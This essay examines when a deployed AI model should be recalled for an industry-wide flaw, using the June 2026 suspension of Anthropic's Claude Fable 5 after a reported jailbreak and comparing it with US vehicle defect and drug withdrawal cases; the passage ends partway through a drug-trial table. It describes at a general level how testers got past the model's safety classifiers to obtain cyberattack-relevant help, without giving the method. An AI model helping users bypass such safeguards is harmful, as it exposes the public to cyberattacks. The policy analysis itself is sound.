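# Criteria for recalling a deployed AI model when the flaw is industry-wide

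## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, and what counts as a recall

A recall removes a product from use, or corrects it while it is in use, because of a safety flaw. Regulators of cars and medicines have run recalls for decades, including for flaws that several makers share. In June 2026 the US government faced the same problem with an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticizes the government for having no binding framework for such a case.

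On 9 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, to a few approved organisations. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using either model without a government licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

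The order followed reports of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other developers' public models could already do what the bypass allowed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company, as Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

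### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Both models run on computers that belong to Anthropic or to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Users reach them through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Because the models' parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, stay with the provider, Anthropic can alter either model or switch it off for everyone at once. The maker of an open-weight model cannot do this, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model themselves.

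Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding weaknesses in software for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers found the weaknesses. Anthropic described Fable 5 as similar in capability to Mythos Preview, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which had fewer.

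A safeguard is any measure that keeps users from getting harmful help from a model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several that Anthropic uses together. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses usage patterns afterwards to find abuse. It also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests or answers that look like help with a cyberattack. Because classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, Anthropic sets them to block a band of requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a user who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier release and accepted that the classifiers would block more legitimate work.

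A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A minor jailbreak only gets answers that the classifier would have blocked out of caution, a narrow harmful one unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic set out these distinctions on 30 June, when it had also begun drafting a common severity scale with other companies. It rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to then as minor, but it was grading its own product, and at least one finding may not fit that rating. According to the newsletter thezvi, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and reported progress towards a universal one. The newsletter cited Anthropic's own release documents for the substantial jailbreak.

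### The hours before the order

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year the company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". They also quarrelled over Project Glasswing. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and later told them of about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it had promptly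 cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

The immediate trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers documented a jailbreak that let them obtain information useful in a cyberattack, and the company told Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call already scheduled about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

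An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details of the threat. These accounts are hard to reconcile, since hours of talks would have given the company some idea of the complaint before the ultimatum. Both come from unnamed people with an interest in how the events are reported.

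David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, gave the public version of the government's case in a post on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or "de-deploy the model". According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the control. Sacks said he based this belief on conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand, though close to the decision.

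The most important disputed fact is whether Anthropic refused to act. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the company's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Both sides agree that Amodei argued during the calls that the bypass was narrow. People who thought the bypass was serious could have taken this as a refusal, even if he also offered to fix it. Much also depends on what officials asked for. Anthropic could have blocked one technique given enough engineering time, but thezvi argued at the time that no developer could have guaranteed that no similar bypass would ever appear.

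The two sides also disagree about the release. Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved the deployment of Fable 5. Officials say that the company failed to honour an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share advanced models with the government before launch. A source close to Anthropic made the weaker claim that the company had notified the government several times and heard no objection, which is easy to confuse with approval under a voluntary scheme.

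Lutnick's letter arrived that evening, and by about 10 pm both models were offline. On its face, the letter only required a licence. But when Amodei called to say the models would have to go offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to the US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### How serious the bypass was

Making the government's case, Sacks wrote that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking ability would get it. He added that Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was dangerous and needed regulation, so it could hardly call a way into it minor. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, cited the danger of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Asked why other developers' models stayed on sale, an administration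 official told Axios that they did not pass the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government first.

Anthropic says the bypass demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known, and that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. It says that outside testers, the US government and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. It disputes that a narrow bypass justifies recalling a model that it says hundreds of millions of people use, and it warns that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a strong interest in making this argument, since it had filed papers for a stock market listing, and Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an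 existential threat to the company.

Anthropic's two public accounts also differ on one point. On 12 June the company wrote that the model had identified vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit one. The first account was therefore incomplete, but the addition does not overturn Anthropic's argument, because the company says every other model it tested could write the same demonstration.

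Anthropic had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents. In Moussouris's view, the researchers had asked the model the kind of question that software defenders ask every day. Moussouris's assessment is somewhat weaker as independent evidence because Anthropic chose to share the report with Moussouris. The signatories of the open letter are harder to discount as a group because they included security leaders at large companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, though they may not all have read the report.

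The government has been slower to show its evidence. An early legal analysis in Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. On 17 July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, had told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call." He said that the department had evaluated the risks of the model's spread and that the government makes its own assessments of advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body. A US official had earlier told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention. If so, the government has test results that could settle much of the argument, but outsiders cannot evaluate them.

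The bypass may not have been the only reason for the controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the controls came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If the suspicion weighed heavily, Commerce was acting partly because of who had the model, which would justify different measures than a flaw in the model would.

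The dispute ended in negotiation. Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by 14 June, but the talks stalled two days later with the controls still in force. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already dealt with the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes insufficient, the US official told Axios. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a set of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed under restriction. Anthropic then secured the return of Fable 5 with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, although testers can rate a system highly overall and still want one weakness fixed.

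### Recall, withdrawal, suspension and rollback

Anthropic called the event a recall, Sacks spoke of de-deploying, and Lutnick's letter covered only licences. These terms have different consequences for a maker and its users, so the differences are worth defining.

A withdrawal ends a product's availability, which for a model served online means switching off access. Companies withdraw old models for ordinary commercial reasons, and a withdrawal counts as a recall only when the reason is a safety flaw. A recall can also happen without a withdrawal, as when a garage replaces a faulty part and returns the car to its owner. A suspension is a withdrawal meant to end once the maker meets stated or negotiated conditions. A rollback returns users to an earlier version of the product, which is often easy with AI models because the older version is still running alongside the new one.

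Commerce's action against Fable 5 was a recall by suspension, though this became clear only in stages. Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so on the evening of 12 June the company had no written list of what to fix. Over the weekend Sacks said publicly that the control would be lifted if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and the two sides worked out the rest in meetings. The episode ended as a correction in use. It also resembled a rollback, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout and customers could fall back on them. Since Fable 5 returned, any request that its classifiers block goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which amounts to a rollback of one request at a time.

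A car recall reaches only the owners who bring their cars in, whereas a developer can withdraw an online model from every user. Anthropic removed Fable 5 from all its users in under five hours, and that speed would appeal to an official who fears an imminent attack. But a developer can also correct an online model for every user at once, which weakens the case for switching it off while the correction is being prepared, unless the danger in the meantime is large.

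### Flaws that every maker shares

An industry-wide flaw is one found in the products of most or all makers, though not always to the same degree. Makers come to share flaws for different reasons, and the reason affects what a regulator can reasonably ask of any one maker.

The simplest case of an industry-wide flaw is a fault in a shared component. Several carmakers may buy the same part from one supplier, and several AI developers may build on the same software library or license the same safety classifier. If the component is faulty, every product containing it is suspect, and a regulator can trace the fault by finding out which products use the component. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Fable 5's bypass arose this way.

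A shared design limit is harder to deal with, because nobody knows how to build the product without the flaw. Vulnerability to jailbreaks seems to be such a limit. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant. That view supports its own case, but Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security specialists share it and know of no technical fix. If a regulator demanded safeguards that nobody could ever bypass, every model would fail. Press accounts suggest that some officials did demand this. Anthropic's warning about halting the industry is a valid objection to that demand, but a much weaker objection to a demand to close one known bypass.

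A flaw shared across the industry may also be more serious in some models than in others. All the leading models may be open to jailbreaks, yet one may be easier to jailbreak or have more dangerous capabilities that a jailbreak would expose. The administration used this kind of reasoning when it singled out Anthropic on the ground that no other public model had reached the level of Mythos. Its handling of OpenAI partly fits that reasoning. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, while OpenAI held back its more advanced successor, GPT-5.6, and discussed the release with officials daily.

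Fable 5 plausibly had a flaw common to all models, but with more dangerous capabilities behind it, so the two sides' general claims are compatible. Their narrower, factual disagreement is about whether the reported bypass gave access to anything that Mythos could do and other public models could not. Anthropic says it did not, and has published the results of its tests on other models. The government's public case rests mainly on how capable the underlying model is. That alone would be a reason to restrict Fable 5 even if nobody had found a jailbreak, but it is little evidence of how serious this jailbreak was.

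When every maker's model has the same flaw, withdrawing one leaves the flaw in all the others and sends that model's users, including any who mean harm, to its competitors. A regulator therefore needs a reason to single one out. Sacks's post contains two possible reasons for acting against Fable 5, that it was more dangerous than its rivals when its safeguards failed and that Anthropic had declined a reasonable request to repair it. Either could be a good reason, but the public evidence for each is incomplete. A less flattering explanation for the choice of Fable 5, and perhaps for the timing of the order, is that Amazon happened to be testing that model and Amazon's chief executive happened to have a call with the White House that week. Those circumstances would not justify singling out Fable 5.

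## How many failures make a vehicle defect

Since the 1970s, US courts have had to decide how much evidence the government needs to force a carmaker to recall a model. The defect threshold is the amount and kind of evidence at which a regulator treats a flaw as requiring a recall. Three appeals court rulings in cases against General Motors (GM) did the most to set it. In one, GM defended itself much as Anthropic did, by showing that its rivals' products behaved the same way.

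The legal test requires that a vehicle contain a defect and that the defect bear on safety. Federal statute defines both terms, but its definition of "defect" is circular because it includes any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. It defines "motor vehicle safety" more usefully, as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident.

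Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify the government and the owners. If the maker does not act, the Secretary of Transportation can order it to notify owners and fix the defect, after giving it a chance to argue its side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, exercises this power but seldom needs to issue an order. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, a law firm's review, makers began 88% of the 997 vehicle and equipment recalls of 2025 without NHTSA involvement, and the rest followed an investigation but not an order. Court rulings on how many failures make a defect therefore matter mostly as a guide to who would win if a maker refused a recall.

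### Overloaded trucks

Between the 1960 and 1965 model years, GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with an optional three-piece wheel, or about 810,000 wheels. Some of the wheels broke suddenly on the road. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident with injuries in 1968, and two years later the regulator ordered GM to notify owners of a defect. GM refused and blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with large campers.

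The government sued GM, relying on the number of wheel failures. GM's files held 2,361 unverified reports of them, according to a document published by the Center for Auto Safety. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported a total of 436 failures, and a statistician projected that it could have found 707 owners with 1,503 failures. Government lawyers argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever the cause. GM answered that only failures on trucks kept within the limits in the owner's manual should count.

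In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both positions. It held that a type of vehicle or part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. Normal operation includes use within the maker's limits and owner abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, but not ordinary wear or unforeseeable abuse.

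The court used "significant" to mean more than a trivial number, which need not be a large share of the products made. Judges should consider the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components, and how important the component is to safe driving. The government does not have to explain why the part fails. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, a significant number of failures creates a presumption of defect, and the maker then has to prove that gross, unforeseeable abuse caused them. The court kept that defence because Congress had aimed at "unreasonable" risks, choosing that word so that officials would use common sense in weighing safety against cost.

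GM had trouble arguing that the overloading surprised it. Its lawyer had told officials in 1969 that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion." GM rated the trucks with these wheels at between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds fully loaded, yet each truck carried a metal plate giving a maximum of 7,500 pounds. A 1965 sales brochure showed a truck carrying a camper and towing a motorboat. A GM vice-president said the company had designed the wheel to take a 15% overload, and experts speaking for consumers replied that this margin was too small.

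The court also accepted that foreseeability has limits. Loading a truck to 12,000 pounds would be outside them, even though a few owners would probably try it. Although the government had won a broad definition of a defect, the court sent the case back for trial because some of the government's own witnesses described heavy overloading, one of them to 9,700 pounds.

### Steering that fails while parking

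The pitman arm helps transmit the turn of the steering wheel to the front wheels. On 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, it could crack and break, leaving the driver unable to steer. GM sold 26,424 replacement arms for those cars, compared with 4,519 for the previous two model years and 4,423 for the following two.

On appeal GM no longer disputed that the arm was defective, but it denied that the defect was dangerous. Its engineers argued that a cracked arm would almost always give way under the heavy strain of parking or a very slow turn, when losing steering does little harm. The cars were about 15 years old, and the government could not document any death or injury from the fault. GM's expert projected less than a 1% chance of one death, and about two injuries, over the remaining life of the roughly 40,000 cars still in use. The trial judge ruled for GM.

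In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as Pitman Arms, the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling. The majority relied on three uncontradicted facts: GM had sold six times as many replacement pitman arms for the affected model years as for neighbouring ones, arms had broken while people were driving, and drivers lose control of the car when the arm breaks. It held that these facts established an unreasonable risk of accidents, without proof that anyone had been hurt.

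Judge Leventhal, who had written the Wheels opinion, agreed that the ruling for GM could not stand but thought the majority had gone too far. He would have let GM try to prove that the arms broke only when it was safe. But he was unimpressed by GM's proof, which estimated the danger from 64 confirmed failures, two of them involving accidents, when sales of replacement arms implied thousands of failures. GM had not tried to show that the 64 were typical, though it could have collected far better data through its dealers. Had the cars been new, Leventhal wrote, the evidence of a defect in such a vital part would have justified an order "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed."

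Leventhal's opinion also helps explain why courts count failures. Every factory produces a few faulty vehicles, and buyers accept some risk of getting one. A regulator has to distinguish these from vehicles with a systematic defect, which affects a whole class. In his view, an unusually high failure rate can reveal such a defect, as can tests showing that the part is likely to fail under normal driving conditions.

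Under this reasoning, a regulator would need to see fewer failures in an AI model. Everyone who uses an online model gets the same one, so a jailbreak that works reliably for one user will usually work for others, and a few repeatable demonstrations could replace hundreds of sworn statements. But they would establish only that the flaw is systematic. The majority in Pitman Arms also knew that every broken arm took control away from a driver, whereas Anthropic and the government dispute whether the reported bypass of Fable 5 gave access to anything dangerous.

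### Skids and rival cars

GM sold 1.1 million of its 1980 X-cars, a family of front-wheel-drive models that included the Chevrolet Citation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Drivers complained that the rear wheels locked too early under braking and sent the car into a spin. GM's test drivers had reported lock-ups before the launch. GM recalled some X-cars in 1981 and more in 1983, and the government then sued for a recall of all of them. By February 1985 NHTSA had more than 4,000 complaints that it was prepared to classify as probable cases, over twice the number of failures projected in Wheels.

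The government lost *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A broken wheel is plainly a failure, but any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough on a slippery enough road, so the government had to show that X-cars skidded where a sound car would not. Its main witnesses were drivers, who could describe a spin but not judge its cause. Engineers on both sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 rival cars, and Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson called these tests the most convincing evidence in the case. Well over half of the rival cars tended to lock their rear wheels first, a higher share than among the X-cars, and NHTSA's test results matched GM's. No test identified a mechanical cause or reproduced the incidents that drivers described.

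In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), the D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling and explained why the large number of complaints had proved so little. In January 1983 NHTSA gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which about 53 million people saw. NHTSA did not tell the networks that the test driver had been told not to ease off the brakes or steer out of the skid. In the next two weeks GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast they had received 124 reports about the 611,651 cars that GM never recalled, a rate similar to that of other models that NHTSA had investigated without finding a defect.

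NHTSA had faced this difficulty before, with reports of Ford cars slipping from park into reverse. It received over 23,000 of them, far more than it ever received about X-cars, but settled without a recall. The court upheld the settlement partly because the driver's own actions seemed to be a critical factor in the incidents, which would have made a defect very hard to prove.

Government lawyers had argued that the rival cars were irrelevant, since a maker should not escape a recall by building cars as bad as everyone else's. The appeals judges did not reject that principle, but they allowed the comparison because it helped to show whether the car or something else had caused the skids. The ruling does not imply that a proven defect stops being one when every maker shares it. If every company's truck wheels had broken on the road, the wheels would probably all have been defective under the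 Wheels test, although that test considers the failure rates of comparable parts.

Jackson had also given a second reason for ruling against the government, on which the appeals court did not rule. He held that a defective car does not necessarily pose an unreasonable risk. That depends on how severe the harm is, how often it happens compared with the general population, how much money it would take to reduce it, and how much safety would be lost in other ways. Making the X-car's rear wheels less likely to lock would have made its front wheels more likely to lock, which would have increased its stopping distance. AI developers face a similar trade-off when they tighten a safety classifier.

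A jailbreak is more like a skid than a broken wheel, because enough effort will probably get past the safeguards of any current model. A regulator following the X-cars ruling would have to show that Fable 5 was easier to jailbreak than comparable models, or that it gave more dangerous help once jailbroken. Like GM, Anthropic told the government that its rivals' products do the same. But GM won in court after both sides had tested the cars and reached the same result, whereas only one side has published a comparison in the dispute over Fable 5.

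### When the failures are few but deadly

The GM cases all involved hundreds or thousands of reported incidents. Air bag inflators have tested whether a very small number of failures can establish a defect. An inflator is a metal canister that fills the bag with gas in a crash. A faulty one can burst and throw fragments into the driver or a passenger, the same danger that led to the large recalls of air bags made by the Japanese company Takata.

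In 2023 NHTSA proposed a recall of roughly 50 million inflators designed by ARC Automotive, an American company that supplied several carmakers. ARC refused to recall them, and carmakers also contested the proposal. NHTSA knew of fewer than ten ruptures in the United States, or fewer than one for every five million inflators. That rate understates the danger to someone in a crash, because an inflator can rupture only when it fires, and most had never fired. If one in twenty had fired, the rate among those would still be below one in 250,000.

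The case for a recall is that a ruptured inflator can kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. On the reasoning in Pitman Arms, the government should not have to wait for more deaths when a part fails so dangerously. But in that case thousands of arms had broken, so the failures could not be attributed to a few bad parts. With so few ruptures, an inflator maker can plausibly blame isolated manufacturing errors, and the very large cost of replacing 50 million inflators to find a few bad ones would have to be weighed against the benefit. No court has decided between these arguments. NHTSA issued a longer version of its proposed decision in 2024. In its account of events in spring 2026, Sidley described a 2024 matter involving inflators, evidently this one, as still pending.

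NHTSA moved much faster against another group of inflators. These carried the marking DTN60DB, which links them to a Chinese company known as DTN. Repair shops had installed them as replacements in used cars, mostly after a crash. On 2 April 2026 the agency published an initial decision citing twelve ruptures. On 29 April it issued its first recall order in decades and banned sales and imports of the inflators.

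The twelve ruptures had caused at least ten deaths. The true proportion of fatal ruptures is probably lower, since ruptures that hurt nobody may have gone unreported, but this is still a terrible record for a safety device. Nobody knows how many of these inflators are in use, because importers apparently brought them in illegally. NHTSA has acknowledged that a traditional recall is unlikely because it has no list of the affected cars. In August a driver in Dallas became the eleventh person to die, according to CollisionWeek, a news service for the collision repair trade.

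The DTN order is weak evidence of where the threshold lies when a maker challenges the agency in court. DTN denies that its products were in American cars, and Sidley's lawyers suggest that the agency moved quickly partly because it expected no serious legal challenge. ARC's customers, by contrast, include large carmakers with strong reasons to go to court.

| Case | Evidence of failure | Products | Approximate rate | Result |
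|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1,503 failures (projected) | 810,000 wheels | 1 in 540 | Sent back for trial |
| Pitman Arms | 26,424 replacement arms sold | 284,456 cars | 1 in 11 | Government won |
| X-cars | Over 4,000 complaints | 1.1 million cars | 1 in 275 | GM won |
| ARC | Fewer than 10 US ruptures | Roughly 50 million inflators | Below 1 in 5 million | Pending in spring 2026 |
| DTN | 12 ruptures at first decision | Unknown | Unknown | Recall ordered |

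By rate alone, the X-cars would have been a stronger case than the wheels. The government lost the X-car case because it could not show that the cars had failed, and no number of complaints could make up for that. NHTSA was willing to act on only twelve ruptures because a rupture is clearly a failure and often a fatal one.

### Deliberate misuse

Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without an electronic immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Thieves shared videos showing how to start the cars in moments, and some of the stolen cars were involved in fatal crashes. State attorneys general asked for a recall. In 2023 NHTSA declined to order one, citing the thieves' criminal conduct. The two companies offered owners a software update.

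That decision is hard to reconcile with Wheels if the only question is what a maker should have foreseen. The truck owners in Wheels had exceeded GM's load limits, and the court took this into account because GM knew that people overload trucks. Carmakers also know that people steal cars. GM won the X-cars case on a comparison with other cars, but the same comparison would have counted against Hyundai and Kia because most rival makers had already fitted immobilisers.

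NHTSA's position still has a reasonable basis. The court in Wheels was concerned with abuse by owners, and it tied foreseeability to the "expected range of actual operation." That range includes an owner carrying a heavy camper but not a thief breaking into a car. The stolen cars steered and braked as their makers intended, and the thieves' driving caused the crashes. Thieves can also take any car with enough effort, so a rule that made theft a defect would need another way to decide which cars to recall. Crime does not always rule out a recall, though, and NHTSA acted against the illegally imported DTN inflators because they burst in normal driving. The refusal in the theft case was an agency's choice not to act, so it carries less weight as precedent than a court ruling.

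A jailbreak resembles both cases. The person responsible is usually a customer, like the truck owner, but acts deliberately and sometimes criminally, like the thief. If a regulator followed the theft decision, it would blame the jailbreaker for any harm and would have no reason to recall the model, even if the jailbreak were universal and anyone could copy it from a website. This goes too far because a safety classifier differs from a wheel. A wheel has to carry a load, and misuse is incidental to that, whereas a classifier's only purpose is to stop people who want harmful help, so it has failed when it lets them through.

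The Wheels rule fits better. Anthropic plainly foresaw jailbreaks, since it built safeguards against them. Under the rule, it would have to argue that a particular bypass required the equivalent of gross abuse. Copying a prompt from a forum would be ordinary abuse, like putting a camper on a pickup. Months of work by a team of specialists might be like loading the truck to 12,000 pounds.

The comparison fails in two ways. A specialist who finds a jailbreak can publish it, and others may then repeat in a minute what took months to discover, whereas one owner's reckless loading does not weaken anyone else's wheels. The rule would also excuse a maker for failing to stop the most determined attackers. A regulator worried about foreign military intelligence, as Commerce was, would have to consider how much harm those attackers could do with the model as well as how hard they had to work.

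The safety margin that Anthropic built into Fable 5's classifiers is also comparable to GM's 15% allowance for overloading. A jailbreak that gets no further than that margin is like a load that exceeds the wheel's rating without breaking it. If Anthropic was right that every reported jailbreak was this minor, none of them was a failure in the sense used in Wheels. The substantial jailbreak attributed to the UK's AI Security Institute would be harder to excuse.

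Sacks argued that Anthropic could hardly call the bypass minor after promoting Mythos as dangerous. The Wheels court did consider what GM had told its customers, but in that case the plate and brochure had encouraged people to overload their trucks, whereas Anthropic's warnings encouraged nobody to misuse a model. The warnings are good evidence that the company foresaw the danger, but they help little in judging how much this bypass exposed.

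The D.C. Circuit said in a note to Wheels that the same component could be defective in one kind of use and sound in another. Police drivers treat their cars more roughly than families do, so failures in police cars might not justify a notice to every owner. The same reasoning would support restricting public access to an AI model while keeping it available to vetted organisations that have a legitimate use for it and little reason to misuse it. Commerce took a similar approach when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again before the public got Fable 5 back.

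## How drug regulators weigh a risk shared by a whole class

Almost every effective medicine harms some of the people who take it, so a drug regulator cannot treat harm alone as a defect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a drug's risks against its benefits and compares the drug with other treatments a patient could use. The courts in the X-cars case compared rival products mainly to find out whether a defect existed, whereas the FDA also compares drugs to judge how much patients would lose if one were no longer available.

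### Recalls, withdrawals and emergency suspensions

Federal regulations (eCFR) divide recalls into three classes by degree of hazard. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to harm anyone.

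A committee of FDA scientists first evaluates the hazard. The regulation, which PocketLaw and FindLaw reprint as *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, requires them to consider whether the product has already caused disease or injury, how serious and how likely further harm is, what the immediate and long-term consequences would be, and which groups, such as children or surgical patients, face the most danger. They must support their conclusions with scientific documentation as fully as they can, and say when a conclusion is only their opinion. None of the listed factors concerns rival products, but the committee may consider other factors.

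Many drug recalls remove particular batches while the drug stays on the market. To end a drug's sale altogether, the FDA can withdraw its approval under section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The grounds include new evidence that the drug is unsafe, a lack of substantial evidence that it works, and an untrue statement in the application (Social Security Administration, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938). The FDA must first notify the maker and offer a hearing. Where appropriate, it also notifies companies that sell "identical, related, or similar" drugs (eCFR, *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*). Because hearings take time, the agency usually asks a company to withdraw a dangerous drug voluntarily and keeps the formal procedure in reserve.

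The law also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services act much faster, by immediately suspending approval of a drug that is an "imminent hazard to the public health" and giving the maker an expedited hearing afterwards. Another eCFR rule extends the suspension to generic copies. Secretaries have hardly ever used this power. The best-known case is phenformin, a diabetes drug that the government suspended in 1977 because it could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood. Its chemical relative metformin carries a much smaller risk of the same condition and later became a standard treatment, so the decision on phenformin would have been a poor guide to how to treat the rest of its class.

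A drug can also become unacceptable without becoming more dangerous if a better drug becomes available. Troglitazone, sold as Rezulin, reached US patients in 1997 as the first of a new class of diabetes drugs. It damaged some patients' livers, in some cases fatally. The FDA at first responded with stronger warnings and more frequent liver tests. In 1999 it approved two similar drugs, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, which appeared to be much safer for the liver, and in March 2000 it asked the maker to withdraw troglitazone.

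Rosiglitazone later came under suspicion of causing heart attacks. The FDA restricted it in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after experts re-examined a large trial. The liver damage was real, so this episode does not mean that the FDA was wrong about troglitazone. But the faults of a newer product have had less time to emerge, and a regulator that removes an older one may be exposing its users to a risk that nobody has yet measured.

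### Why Bextra went and Celebrex stayed

Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen and naproxen, can cause dangerous bleeding in the stomach and gut. They work by blocking two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and drug companies hoped that a drug aimed mainly at COX-2 would relieve pain with less bleeding. By 2004 three such drugs, called COX-2 inhibitors, were on sale in the United States: Merck's Vioxx (rofecoxib) and Pfizer's Celebrex (celecoxib) and Bextra (valdecoxib).

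Merck withdrew Vioxx voluntarily in September 2004 because of a trial called APPROVe, which tested whether the drug could prevent colon growths. Patients took either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for up to three years. Those on Vioxx had about twice the risk of a serious cardiovascular event, and the difference appeared only after about 18 months. Other trials then raised the same concern about the remaining two drugs.

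Two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), reviewed the evidence and recommended a response in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. They concentrated on heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes. The table gives the main results. A ratio of 2 means that these events happened twice as often in the group taking the COX-2 inhibitor as in the comparison group.

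| Trial | Drug | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVe | Vioxx, 25 mg once a day | Placebo | About 2 |
| VIGOR | Vioxx, 50 mg once a day | Naproxen | About 2 |
| APC | Celebrex, 200 mg twice a day | Placebo | 2.5 |
| APC | Celebrex, 400 mg twice a day | Placebo | 3.4 |
| PreSAP | Celebrex, 400 mg once a day | Placebo | 1.1 |
| CLASS | Celebrex, 400 mg twice a day | Ibuprofen and diclofenac | No difference |
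| Two heart bypass trials | Bextra, after an injected form of it | Placebo | About 2 |

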